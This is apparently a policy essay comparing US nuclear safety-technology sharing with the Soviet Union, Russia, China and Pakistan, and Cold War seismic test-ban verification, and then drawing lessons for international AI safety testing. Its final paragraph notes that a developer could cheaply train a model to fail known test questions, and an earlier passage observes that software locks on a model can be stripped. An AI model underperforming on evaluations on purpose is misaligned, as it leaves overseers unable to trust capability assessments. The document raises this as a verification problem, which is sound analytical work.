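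*Keep your enemies safer* (2024), by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compares four periods in which the United States could have helped another nuclear power secure its weapons. American officials shared safety technology with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s and with Russia from 1994, but withheld it from China in the 1990s and from Pakistan after its 1998 tests. Ding attributes the difference to how complex the technology was and whether the two sides' engineers already met regularly. If he is right, scientific contact is sometimes a precondition for sharing safety technology, a stronger claim than the evidence on envoys and attachés could support.

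### Locks and sensors

A permissive action link is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon. Nobody can arm the weapon without the right code, which the country's leaders withhold until they decide to use the weapon. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s, when it kept large numbers of weapons in Europe and worried that a few soldiers, or an ally in a crisis, might seize one. The first versions were little more than combination locks. Later ones were electronic, allowed only a few wrong guesses, and sat so deep inside the warhead that a thief would have had to rebuild much of the weapon to bypass them.

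An environmental sensing device protects against accidents by blocking the arming signal until the weapon has gone through the physical conditions of real use, such as the acceleration of a missile launch. A warhead that falls off a truck or burns in a hangar doesn't go through those conditions, so it stays unarmed.

Designers can also surround the nuclear core with an insensitive high explosive, a conventional explosive that is hard to set off by fire or impact. A warhead is "one-point safe" if an accidental detonation at any single point of the explosive produces no significant nuclear yield. Both features are part of the warhead's basic design, so they are among the most sensitive safety subjects two nuclear states could discuss.

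### Why share with one rival and not another?

Scholars of nuclear assistance usually explain such decisions by two risks. The first is proliferation, since the help might improve the recipient's arsenal or leak to a third country. A state that trusts the locks on its weapons can also spread them more widely and keep more of them ready to fire. The second is political, because legislators and allies may punish a government that appears to help an enemy. On this view, the United States shares when both risks are low.

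Ding argues that sharing also depends on how complex the technology is. Rivals can share a simple device just by describing the idea. A competent engineer who hears that a weapon can have a coded lock can design one without further help. But a modern lock or sensor has to fit the wiring, firing system and layout of a particular warhead, and much of the skill of fitting it is tacit knowledge. To get useful advice, the recipient has to describe its weapon to a rival that might want to disable it, and the supplier has to explain devices that protect its own weapons. Ding argues that states take these risks only where their engineers already work together often enough to trust each other and to know which questions not to ask.

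His four cases fit this pattern:

| Recipient and period | Complexity of the technology | Prior contact between engineers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Low | Very little | Shared |
| China, 1990–99 | High | Limited | Withheld |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | High | Very little | Withheld |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | High | Extensive | Shared |

### The Soviet Union and Pakistan

The Kennedy administration wanted the Soviet Union to fit locks to its nuclear weapons too. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described these locks, called permissive action links, in a public speech at the University of Michigan. The United States could share the idea without sending engineers to a Soviet laboratory or handing over drawings, and doing so revealed almost nothing about how a warhead worked. Soviet weapons later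 had comparable controls, though it is hard to establish how much they owed to American hints. The case still shows that a state can share a simple safety idea with an enemy when relations are very bad.

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials feared that militants or sympathetic officers might get hold of a Pakistani weapon. The United States paid for equipment and training to guard Pakistan's nuclear sites but did not provide permissive action links. One obstacle was the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids the five nuclear powers it recognises from helping any other state, including Pakistan, make nuclear weapons.

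Pakistan's own suspicion was another obstacle. The New York Times reported in 2007 that Pakistani officials feared American locks might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let Washington disable the weapons. The fear was reasonable, because a recipient can rule out a hidden weakness only by taking the device apart and understanding all of it. The supplier will usually refuse to allow that, since its own weapons rely on similar devices. Engineers who had worked together for years might have found a way round the problem, for instance by explaining the principles and leaving Pakistan to build its own locks, but the American and Pakistani weapons programmes had no such history. Because the law, the suspicion and the lack of contact all worked against sharing, we cannot tell from this case which mattered most.

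### Russia and the warhead safety exchange

Cooperation with Russia began with work on containers, according to participants' accounts in *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (2023). In November 1991, weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved, a delegation led by the weapons scientist Viktor Mikhailov came to Washington and asked for emergency equipment and plutonium containers. During 1992, engineers at Sandia, one of the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, worked with Rady Ilkaev of the Russian weapons institute VNIIEF on a container that could survive fires and crashes. The subject was unclassified, and both sides understood it completely.

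That December, on the sidelines of a meeting at Los Alamos, some of the Russian visitors asked to talk about dismantling warheads. Paul White of Los Alamos passed the request to Washington and heard nothing back. Sandia went ahead without waiting for a formal agreement. Roger Hagengruber, a Sandia vice president, set up a $1 million account from the weapons budget, and the State Department approved joint seminars. In July 1993 six Americans met about thirty Russians in Yekaterinburg, where they planned workshops on risk assessment and transport security and decided that a shared glossary would be useful. By the end of September the laboratories had 40 small projects under way, worth $500,000 in total, and had dealt with several hundred Russian specialists.

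The two governments began talks on a formal agreement only in August 1993 and signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement on 16 December 1994. By then the engineers had been meeting for more than two years, and some had met in the 1980s during talks on how the two countries could measure each other's nuclear tests. Ding's theory predicts this order of events. In March 1996 President Clinton followed the agreement with a directive on cooperation with Russia over stockpile safety and test-ban monitoring. The directive appears in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' document list *Nuclear Weapons*.

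The agreement itself raises a doubt about how Ding classifies the case. In the U.S. and Russian governments' *Exchange of Technical Information in the Field of Nuclear Warhead Safety* (1994), the parties limited themselves to unclassified information in three areas:

- the safety and security of warheads during dismantlement;
- technology to protect warheads "through external means";
- assessment of published material about warhead design, leading to recommended criteria for what people should publish in future.

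A lock or sensor inside a warhead is not an external means of protection. The parties could add subjects by agreement, and their engineers may well have discussed internal devices in general terms. But the written agreement covered know-how about handling, guarding and dismantling weapons. Sharing this was difficult enough to need joint experiments and repeated visits, but it exposed much less than sharing a permissive action link would have. Close contact may therefore have made it possible to share moderately sensitive technology with Russia, but this does not prove that the United States gave Russia the locks from American warheads.

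The procedures were also cautious. A steering committee drawn from both countries' energy and defence ministries had to approve the programme by consensus. Each side could mark information as sensitive and limit who saw it, and either could leave with six months' notice. The recipient also gave up any claim for damage caused by using what it received. A government that suspected sabotage would have struggled to sign that clause, which suggests that by 1994 the Russians had decided the American engineers were not trying to trick them.

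### China asks and the United States refuses

*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) gives the fullest account of the Chinese case. Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and helped start both the Russian and the Chinese exchanges. According to Hecker, China asked for permissive action links well before the period Ding studied. Harold Agnew, an earlier director of Los Alamos, visited the Chinese test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen in 1982 and brought home a request for help with the locks. Department of Energy officials refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it, and Agnew thought them very short-sighted.

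The legal argument was weaker than it sounds. The treaty bans assistance to prevent new nuclear powers from emerging, and it counts China as an existing one because China tested in 1964, before the 1967 cutoff. Lawyers could still have found grounds for caution, but those probably would not have stopped officials who wanted to help, so it is more likely that the officials did not want to.

Contacts grew anyway, mostly through Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University with close ties to the Chinese weapons programme. He brought five of its scientists to Los Alamos in 1988, including Yu Min, whom the Chinese call the father of their hydrogen bomb. Five Americans went to Lop Nur in 1990, and their hosts knew that three of them worked in intelligence analysis. In 1994 a Chinese delegation toured all three American weapons laboratories, and Hecker made two trips to China.

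Los Alamos scientists concluded from these visits that Chinese warheads relied on careful handling for their safety. The weapons apparently were not one-point safe and did not use insensitive explosives. Hecker's hosts said they were interested in working on these problems, and he recommended starting with weapons safety, basic science, nonproliferation and the conversion of defence work to civilian uses.

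*The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle 1998) dates the program's official start to July 1994, when the State Department's Robert Einhorn wrote to the Department of Energy asking it to establish contacts between American and Chinese scientists. Hecker argues that the letter only authorised contacts that more than a decade of visits had prepared the way for. Both accounts are compatible with Ding's theory, and Hecker's illustrates it well.

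The State Department restricted the programme with China to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear materials. Officials from six government bodies supervised every interaction, because many in Washington worried about Chinese espionage and about possible Chinese help to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. The Department of Energy brought in more of its laboratories, China brought in its civilian institutes, and the weapons scientists who had got to know each other lost touch. Workshops began in 1996. The largest event was a week-long demonstration in Beijing in June 1998 of equipment for guarding and accounting for nuclear materials. The two sides held only some early discussions about warhead safety.

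China made some of the improvements by itself. In July 1996, in its last test before signing the nuclear test ban treaty, it reportedly demonstrated a device with insensitive explosives. Los Alamos had guessed in 1994 that Russia might already have helped China with permissive action links. If so, the American refusal did not keep them from China, and the United States missed a chance to learn how China controlled its weapons.

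But personal contact did not make the Chinese scientists fully open. On 7 October 1994, while Hecker's group was visiting the weapons complex in Mianyang, China carried out a nuclear test at Lop Nur. Hecker did not know about the test at the time, though Hu Side, who ran the complex and was hosting him that week, presumably did.

### How the exchange with China ended

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate whether American companies had given China missile technology while using Chinese rockets to launch satellites. That October the committee widened its inquiry to espionage at the nuclear laboratories. Documents that an informant gave the CIA in 1995 had shown that China had details of the W-88, a modern American submarine warhead. In January 1999 the committee finished a classified report concluding that China had stolen design information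 on the most advanced American weapons. In March a front-page story in The New York Times pointed to Los Alamos, and the laboratory fired the scientist Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and he later pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information.

A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah confirmed in April 1999 that China had obtained classified design information by spying, which had probably sped up its weapons work. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones, and it asked for a separate assessment of scientific contacts that would consider their possible value for safety. The exchange programme can't have been the source of the informant's documents, because they reached the CIA a year before the programme's first workshop. The looser visits of the 1980s are harder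 to rule out as a source. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* defends the exchange, arguing that it had elaborate controls from the beginning and was only starting to produce benefits.

American agencies and members of Congress still discouraged contact, and the Chinese government broke off relations with the laboratories. When relations between the two governments improved in 2003 and 2004, Hu Side told Hecker that he wanted to resume the programme. General Qian Shaojun, a senior figure in the Chinese weapons programme, asked for an official American letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The Bush administration could agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial", because the Cox report had convinced too many officials that only China had gained. The wording mattered to the Chinese scientists because the Chinese public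 had read the report and concluded that the scientists had stolen their achievements. Neither the Bush nor the Obama administration sent the letter, and the weapons laboratories never resumed the programme.

Civilian cooperation recovered better. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American and Chinese specialists improved the protection of radioactive materials at eight sites, and in 2016 China opened a nuclear security training centre that the two countries had planned together. Hecker believes that China's weapons complex benefited through the country's civilian institutes, but he admits that the Americans could not tell how much because they had lost direct contact with it. According to NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, strategic competition has since derailed official US-Chinese engagement on nuclear security. NTI helped host an unofficial dialogue at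 the training centre in July 2026.

### Did contact make the difference?

Four cases are too few to separate the effect of contact from that of everything else that varied. Complexity is low in only one case, which is also the only one from before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the other three, sharing occurred alongside contact, but also alongside good political relations. In the early 1990s, Russia was poor, on friendly terms with the United States, and possibly about to lose control of its weapons. The American government had money for the problem and a strong motive to spend it. Perhaps the same goodwill allowed the engineers to meet and the governments to sign agreements.

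Comparing Russia with China makes this worry more serious. The same American laboratories tried to build both programmes in the same years, with the same supporter at the Department of Energy. They had considerable freedom with the Russians but very little with the Chinese. Hecker attributes the difference mostly to politics, so the lack of contact with the Chinese was partly a result of American reluctance. Contact may still be necessary, since a president's order could not by itself make a Russian engineer trust an American one. But the Chinese case gives little reason to think that good relations between scientists can overcome a government's distrust of the other side.

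Russia and China also differed in how much they still had to learn. China signed the test ban after about 45 nuclear tests, compared with 715 for the Soviet Union and 1,054 for the United States. Hecker says that Americans dealt with the Russians as peers, whereas China would clearly have gained more knowledge than it gave. Information that a Russian designer already had might have been valuable to a Chinese one. This proliferation risk is the older explanation, and it accounts for the different treatment of Russia and China about as well as Ding's theory does.

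Ding relies partly on interviews, and Hecker's account and the Russian roundtable are recollections by people who built the programmes, were proud of them, and could be expected to credit their success to personal trust. Their disagreement about government's role makes them more believable. Ilkaev thinks the Russian work went quickly because the top leaders of both countries approved it, while Hagengruber says it went well until Washington became too involved and started wasting money.

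All four cases also have the same supplier, so Russian help to China would make a useful fifth. The two countries' weapons institutes began working together in 1992 after three decades of separation, and judging by Russian publications they still do. The claim that Russia helped China with permissive action links by 1994 rests on one American guess. If it is true, Russia shared a complex technology after at most two years of renewed contact, which would suggest that Ding overestimates how much preparation is needed.

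The order of events in Russia makes Ding's mechanism plausible, and nothing in the Chinese or Pakistani case contradicts it. But the evidence that contact had an effect independent of politics is weak.

### A permissive action link for AI?

American officials have called for a "permissive action link for AI", an idea Ding discusses at the end of his study. The phrase could mean a control that stops anyone from running a powerful model, or firing an AI-guided weapon, without authorisation. Designers can make a warhead useless to a thief who tampers with it, but anyone with a copy of a model and enough computing power can alter the file, including any lock that exists only in the software. A serious lock on a model would therefore have to involve the chips or the data centre, and two governments that designed one together would learn a great deal about each other's most valuable hardware. By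 Ding's reasoning, the United States and China would be especially unlikely to share that knowledge.

His distinction between simple and complex know-how transfers better to AI testing. A published document can convey some useful ideas, such as the advice to give a model many attempts at each task. Capability elicitation is closer to fitting a sensor into a warhead. Testers learn it by working on particular models, and the same skill helps developers improve them. Hecker thinks China mainly wanted to understand how the American laboratories did research, more than to obtain any particular secret. Cooperation on safety depends on this kind of tacit knowledge, which is also what a rival most wants.

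RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws two lessons from permissive action links. One is that the United States should be careful not to advance Chinese AI while making it safer, so it might do better to avoid technical cooperation and discuss risk management protocols or incident reporting. The other is that contact between experts now may make cooperation possible later. These lessons conflict because officials can negotiate a reporting rule without involving testers, who would then be strangers to each other when their governments needed them. Sandia and its Russian partners avoided this by starting with a real but unclassified technical problem. An equivalent for AI would be a small joint test on a harmless task.

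Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and lists the usual objections to the comparison: AI is software and hard to monitor, private companies lead its development, it changes very quickly, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful, partly because it helps show which nuclear policies would fail for AI. That is true, but if the comparison is useful even where it doesn't fit, it is better for raising questions than for making predictions.

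The two differences that matter most for sharing safety know-how are who holds it and how fast the technology changes. The nuclear laboratories worked for their governments, and a director like Hecker could invite his Chinese counterpart and show him round. Much of the best knowledge about testing AI models belongs to companies that hide it from their competitors at home, let alone from China. It took four years to get from Einhorn's letter to the demonstration in Beijing, but the delay did no harm because the equipment for guarding plutonium hardly changed in that time. If AI testers took four years to hold their first demonstration, their methods would be designed for models no longer in use.

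AI safety tests are, however, easier for rivals to verify than weapon locks. The United States could not check whether a rival had installed a permissive action link, or installed it properly, so it would have had to take the benefit on trust. Two states that run the same test on the same model both get a result right away, and each can check whether the other's makes sense.

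## Have rival states' scientists ever agreed how to measure a dangerous technology?

The closest precedent for rivals agreeing on AI tests is the measurement of underground nuclear explosions. These explosions send out waves that seismometers pick up thousands of kilometres away, so rivals can measure each other's tests even though they cannot inspect the safety devices inside each other's warheads. During the Cold War, Soviet and Western seismologists worked out how to recognise the waves and estimate the size of an explosion from them. The scientists solved most of the detection problem in about ten years, but their governments took more than thirty to settle the argument over size and ratify a limit that depended on it.

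### The Geneva conference of 1958

By the mid-1950s, fallout from atmospheric nuclear tests had alarmed the public, and both superpowers were willing to discuss a test ban. In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed a meeting of technical experts. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, first refused, saying that a ban was a political matter, but then accepted. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, show that the two governments never agreed on what the meeting was for. The Soviets expected the experts to work out the details of a ban that was bound to follow, while the Americans expected them to find out whether anyone could monitor a ban at all.

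The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. One Western team, drawn from four countries, faced separate delegations from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania, though Scoville, in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, a CIA account, treats it as in effect a meeting between the Soviet Union and the West. The experts soon agreed that instruments could detect tests in the air and the sea. Underground tests were much harder, because only seismic waves would give them away and earthquakes make seismic waves too. The experts also had data from just one contained underground nuclear explosion, an American test called Rainier, with a yield of 1.7 kilotons. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT.)

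The experts accepted one way of telling explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so its first wave should move the ground up at every station, while an earthquake's should move it down at some. Western experts pointed out that a dishonest operator could reverse the reading by switching a few wires, so a suspect country could not be trusted to run all the stations itself.

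The delegations then argued about how many monitoring stations, which they called control posts, were needed. The Soviets wanted 100 to 110. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 to identify 90% of events down to one kiloton. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, plus ten ships. Some accounts, such as the N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report*, include the ships and give a total of 170 to 180. Penney expected his network to identify 90% of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the rest, which the Soviets estimated at 20 a year and the Americans at 100.

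The conference recommended a system based on Penney's plan. In seven weeks, scientists from hostile states had agreed on a design for a global monitoring network, but not on who could send the inspectors. The West wanted every unidentified event to trigger an inspection, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for each member.

### New data reopen the question

Formal negotiations on a ban began on 31 October. That same month the United States carried out Hardtack II, another series of underground tests in Nevada, and on 5 January 1959 the chief American negotiator gave his Soviet counterpart the results. The explosions had produced weaker signals than expected, so a five-kiloton test would look like a smaller earthquake than the experts had assumed, and small earthquakes are far more common than large ones. The Americans now thought that Penney's network could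 identify events reliably only down to about 20 kilotons.

Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be impossible to tell from a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s seismologists knew the true number was about zero. Richards and Zavales trace the mistake to several separate estimates that all erred in the same direction. For instance, Romney assumed that the world had about 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, but the modern figure is about 7,500. The experts had based their 1958 conclusions on one explosion, and the Americans based their correction on two, because only two of the eight shots in the new series gave good enough data.

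Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation made matters worse by calculating that a state could reduce the signal from an explosion by a factor of up to 300 by setting it off in a very large cavity. An American review panel thought a factor of ten more likely. The physicist Hans Bethe, who helped to present the theory in Geneva, recalled that "the Russians seemed stunned". They asked why a country that wanted an agreement was spending money on ways to evade it. The Soviets saw the work as an accusation, although anyone who checks a monitoring system has to look for ways to beat it.

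In late 1959 a second group of experts tried to settle the dispute over the Nevada data. The Soviets made the legalistic objection that the Americans had not used the seismometers specified in 1958. Their stronger objection was that the Americans had averaged in readings from stations 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres away, where the Earth's structure makes seismic waves unusually weak, and this lowered the measured size of the explosions. The group could not agree on a joint conclusion, so it attached to its report some agreed recommendations and a separate statement from each of the three delegations.

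In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests legal. The treaty set up no monitoring system.

The failure greatly helped seismology, however. The United States, which had been spending about $0.7 million a year on the field, started a research programme called Vela Uniform and had spent about $450 million on it by 1970, according to Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna's *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, a history of the Norwegian institute that monitors nuclear tests. The programme paid for 125 standard stations in more than 60 countries. In the early 1960s seismologists noticed that explosions produce much weaker waves along the Earth's surface than earthquakes of similar strength do. This difference proved far more reliable for telling the two apart than the direction of the first movement.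 By the late 1960s seismologists could do what the United States had asked of them in 1963.

### The Group of Scientific Experts

Experts continued to meet occasionally in Geneva. After a meeting in July 1973, two young Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, decided that occasional meetings would never produce anything concrete, according to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025). They wanted a permanent group with a mandate from governments. The disarmament conference in Geneva created one, the Group of Scientific Experts, on 22 July 1976. Its members came from both blocs and from neutral countries, and a Chinese expert was attending by 1986.

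The Group had the narrow job of specifying a seismic monitoring system for a treaty that nobody was yet obliged to negotiate. By March 1978 it had a basic design that included more than 50 stations, a data exchange system, and international centres to process the data. Stations would routinely send brief measurements of each signal, such as its arrival time and strength, but would send full recordings only on request, partly because the data travelled by telex.

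Members then tested the design in three large trials:

- In 1984, 75 stations in 37 countries sent brief measurements to centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington.
- In 1991 a similar number took part, added a centre in Canberra, and also exchanged full recordings.
- From 1995 to 2000, 60 countries sent data to a single centre near Washington, much of it continuously.

The system tested in the last trial became the basis for the seismic network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which governments negotiated from 1994 to 1996.

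Dahlman chaired the Group from 1983. In *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?* (2013), he attributes its success to its official status, its long mandate and its stable leadership, with only two chairmen in twenty years. Official status made it easier for governments to pay for stations and trials, and they did not have to promise a treaty. Dahlman is hardly neutral about a group he led, but the network's detection of all six North Korean nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017 is good evidence for his view.

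The measurement system has worked for decades even though the treaty it was meant to support is still not in force. Some of the 44 states that must ratify the treaty have not done so, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, according to the Norwegian institute NORSAR.

### One reading, two yields

The Group worked mainly on detecting tests, and a separate dispute concerned their size. On 3 July 1974 President Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Seismology had little to do with the choice of limit. The American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but the Secretary of Defense insisted on at least 150.

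Seismologists estimate yield in two steps. They measure the magnitude of the seismic waves, *m*, and then convert it into a yield in kilotons, *Y*, with a formula based on earlier explosions of known size:

$$m = a + b\,\log_{10} Y, \qquad\text{so}\qquad Y = 10^{(m-a)/b}.$$

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the rock. Beneath Nevada the upper mantle is hot and absorbs much of the waves' energy. Beneath the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, the rock lets more of it through, so the same bomb produces a larger magnitude there. Published values for Nevada are *a* = 3.92 and *b* = 0.81, and for the Balapan area of the Semipalatinsk site *a* = 4.45 and *b* = 0.75. Suppose that a Soviet test registers a magnitude of 6.1. The two formulas give

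$$Y_{\text{Semipalatinsk}} = 10^{(6.1-4.45)/0.75} \approx 158 \text{ kt}, \qquad Y_{\text{Nevada}} = 10^{(6.1-3.92)/0.81} \approx 491 \text{ kt}.$$

The test is 5% over the limit when calculated with the Soviet constants, well within the method's error, but more than three times the limit with the Nevada constants, which would be a flagrant violation. The instrument readings are correct, and the dispute is entirely about which constants to use.

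American scientists had good reason to expect the Nevada formula to overestimate yields elsewhere. When the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska in 1965, the formula put it at 300 kilotons. In 1960 the Soviets had reported that 660 tons of ordinary explosive, fired underground in Central Asia, produced waves as strong as those of a five-kiloton test in Nevada. Latter refused to believe the report because it came without supporting details. Also in 1960, both governments were willing to ban tests above magnitude 4.75, which the Americans equated with about 20 kilotons. Later formulas equate that magnitude with about 10 kilotons in Nevada and 2.5 at Semipalatinsk, so the apparently equal limit would have been four times as strict for the Soviet Union.

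### Did the Soviet Union cheat?

After the 150-kiloton limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviets denied any violation. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific reviewers agreed unanimously that its estimates needed a correction for the difference in rock between the US and Soviet test sites. To avoid missing a real violation, they recommended a correction only about half as large as the data suggested, according to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993).

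The Air Force's constants were secret, but the published ones allow a rough estimate of the effect of applying half the correction. A Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons would have a magnitude of about 6.08. For that magnitude, the uncorrected Nevada formula gives a yield of 467 kilotons. Half the correction lowers this to about 265, so a compliant test would still have looked like a serious violation.

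From 1981 to 1990, American administrations repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, attributed the charges to a failure to allow for differences between the US and Soviet test sites. Seismologists who calculated yields from surface waves found that the seven largest Soviet tests up to 1982 were nearly identical and close to 150 kilotons, as one would expect if the country were testing right up to the limit. With the best estimate of the correction for site differences, a few Soviet tests still came out above 150 kilotons, but no more than random error would produce.

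The random error was also disputed. The government described its method as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300. A Pentagon official told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a state planning a 300-kiloton test would have less than one chance in 40 of a reading of 150 or below and an equal chance of one above 600, since it could not control the direction of the error.

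Better methods would also have shrunk the error. If each of *Z* independent methods has an uncertainty factor of *K*, combining them gives

$$F = K^{1/\sqrt{Z}},$$

so three methods that are each good to a factor of two are together good to a factor of about 1.5. Officials continued to quote the factor for one method.

Christopher Paine worked for an environmental group that campaigned against nuclear tests, and Gregory van der Vink for a consortium that ran seismic stations, so neither was disinterested. But the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology, supported their main technical point in 1988 when it also found no sound basis for the charges.

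The two governments had planned for this problem. In 1974 they agreed to give each other the true yields of two tests from each geologically distinct area, which would have determined the constants. But they would exchange the yields only when the treaty was ratified. The Senate held back because some senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately, and that delay was part of the reason the measurements stayed uncertain.

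### American instruments near the Soviet site

Private scientists found a way around the deadlock. On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group where Paine later worked, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around each country's main test site. Researchers from three American universities had the first one running in Kazakhstan by 9 July, according to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*. The Soviet Union had for years resisted foreign inspection, which it saw as a cover for spying, but its leadership formally endorsed the agreement that same day, in *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986).

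The American government was much less helpful. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) explains that the Reagan administration would let Soviet seismologists visit the sites near the Nevada test range only if they also watched a demonstration of its preferred measuring technique. The Soviets declined, so the seismologists had to help choose the sites without seeing them. The group expected to spend $2.4 million in the first year.

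In September 1987 the two teams set off three large chemical explosions in Kazakhstan to test how well the stations detected them. The following spring Soviet scientists brought their instruments to a similar experiment in Nevada. Thomas Cochran, who ran the project for NRDC, concluded from the results that the Russians would have more trouble monitoring a test ban than the Americans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Scientists Call Blast Tests a Success*. The geology that had made Soviet tests look too large also made American ones harder to detect.

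Amramina and Pilipenko, in *Советско-американский проект* ("The Soviet-American Project"), credit the project with getting stalled talks moving and showing that the accusations against the Soviet Union were wrong. That probably overstates its effect, because the Soviet Union had stopped its own tests in August 1985 and wanted the United States to join in, so Moscow already had good reason to accept the scientists' offer. The scientists did show that foreigners could run instruments near a Soviet test site. In April 1988 an American university consortium and the US Geological Survey began a larger programme with the Soviet Academy, whose plans eventually included about 20 stations on former Soviet territory.

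### Each side measures the other's bomb

President Reagan wanted to replace seismic estimates with a technique called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. The administration said the result was accurate to within a factor of 1.3. Critics replied that a calibrated seismic network would do about as well, and that CORRTEX couldn't catch secret tests because it required the testing country to let foreigners drill near the bomb. A recently departed Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that some colleagues saw this limitation as an advantage, since talks about CORRTEX delayed talks about a complete ban.

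In August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site in the Joint Verification Experiment. At the Nevada test, CORRTEX, the method Washington trusted, reportedly gave readings of 155 to 163 kilotons, over the legal limit. Soviet stations abroad used seismic measurement, which Washington distrusted, and got 140 kilotons, under the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS said 140 was the planned yield. The Americans insisted that their test was legal, and it very likely was, because the CORRTEX readings were within that method's normal error of 140.

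In *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion of the joint verification experiment*, Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990) estimated the Soviet explosion at 118 kilotons, using recordings from four stations within 750 kilometres. They used waves that travel through the crust, which are less affected by the hot rock below.

The two governments exchanged the promised yields in June 1988, 14 years after agreeing to do so. The United States then refused to publish the Soviet figures, although the Soviets had apparently consented. In 1989 a Soviet journal printed the yields of many other tests. A Norwegian station had recorded suitable waves from four of them, and the yields estimated from those waves were all within a factor of 1.3 of the Soviet figures. In this small sample, seismic methods matched the accuracy claimed for CORRTEX.

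In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped alleging likely violations and said only that "past evidence suggested" them. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously on 25 September 1990. By then the United States had carried out about 220 underground tests since the limit took effect, and the Soviet Union about 278.

### What the scientists could settle

| Task | Time the work took | What depended on political leaders |
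|---|---|---|
| Design a network of control posts | Seven weeks in 1958 | Who could order an inspection |
| Tell explosions from earthquakes reliably | About ten years from 1958 | Whether to ban underground tests at all |
| Design a system for sharing data | Under two years from 1976 | Treaty talks, which began in 1994 |
| Put American instruments near the Soviet site | Six weeks in 1986 | Soviet consent |
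| Calibrate the Soviet site with official yields | 14 years from 1974 | Release of the yields |

Scientists usually worked fast once they had permission. The last task needed almost no research but took longest because it depended on a decision to hand over some numbers. In 1958, however, the experts moved too quickly and gave their governments a precise answer based on very little data. When it proved unreliable a few months later, opponents of a ban had a strong argument against trusting the experts' next answer.

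Van der Vink and Paine think the real obstacle in the 1980s was that the American agencies judging whether limits on nuclear tests could be verified also opposed tighter limits. This seems right for that decade, but it fits the years around 1960 less well, because Eisenhower wanted a ban and the technical doubts, though exaggerated, were sincere.

### Would AI tests be easier or harder?

The Soviet Union could not stop seismic waves from its nuclear tests from reaching Norway, so Western scientists had data to argue about even when relations were at their worst. With AI, a rival state can test the models that a foreign company sells or publishes, but a model kept in the company's own data centre produces no signal that can be detected from abroad. Someone inside the country would have to test it and report the result honestly.

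Members of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty share recordings from monitoring stations, and each government decides for itself what happened, so none has to accept a rival's verdict. An AI equivalent would be to share full records of what a model did in a test, so that another government could score them itself. Those records would expose far more information than a seismogram does.

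A bomb's yield also has a true value, which the country that set it off can determine independently by analyzing the radioactive debris. AI testers have no such check when two institutes score the same model at 30% and 60%. Provided that nobody had leaked the tasks, the higher score deserves more weight, because the model can do at least what the second institute saw it do. But neither institute knows how much higher a third institute's score would be.

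Hiding what an AI model can do is probably easier than hiding a nuclear test. In the 1960s the Americans tried to prepare an underground cavity to muffle an explosion of just 100 tons. They expected to spend a year and $3.2 million, and by 1965 they had spent more than that without starting on the cavity itself. For much less money, a developer could train a model to fail a known set of test questions.

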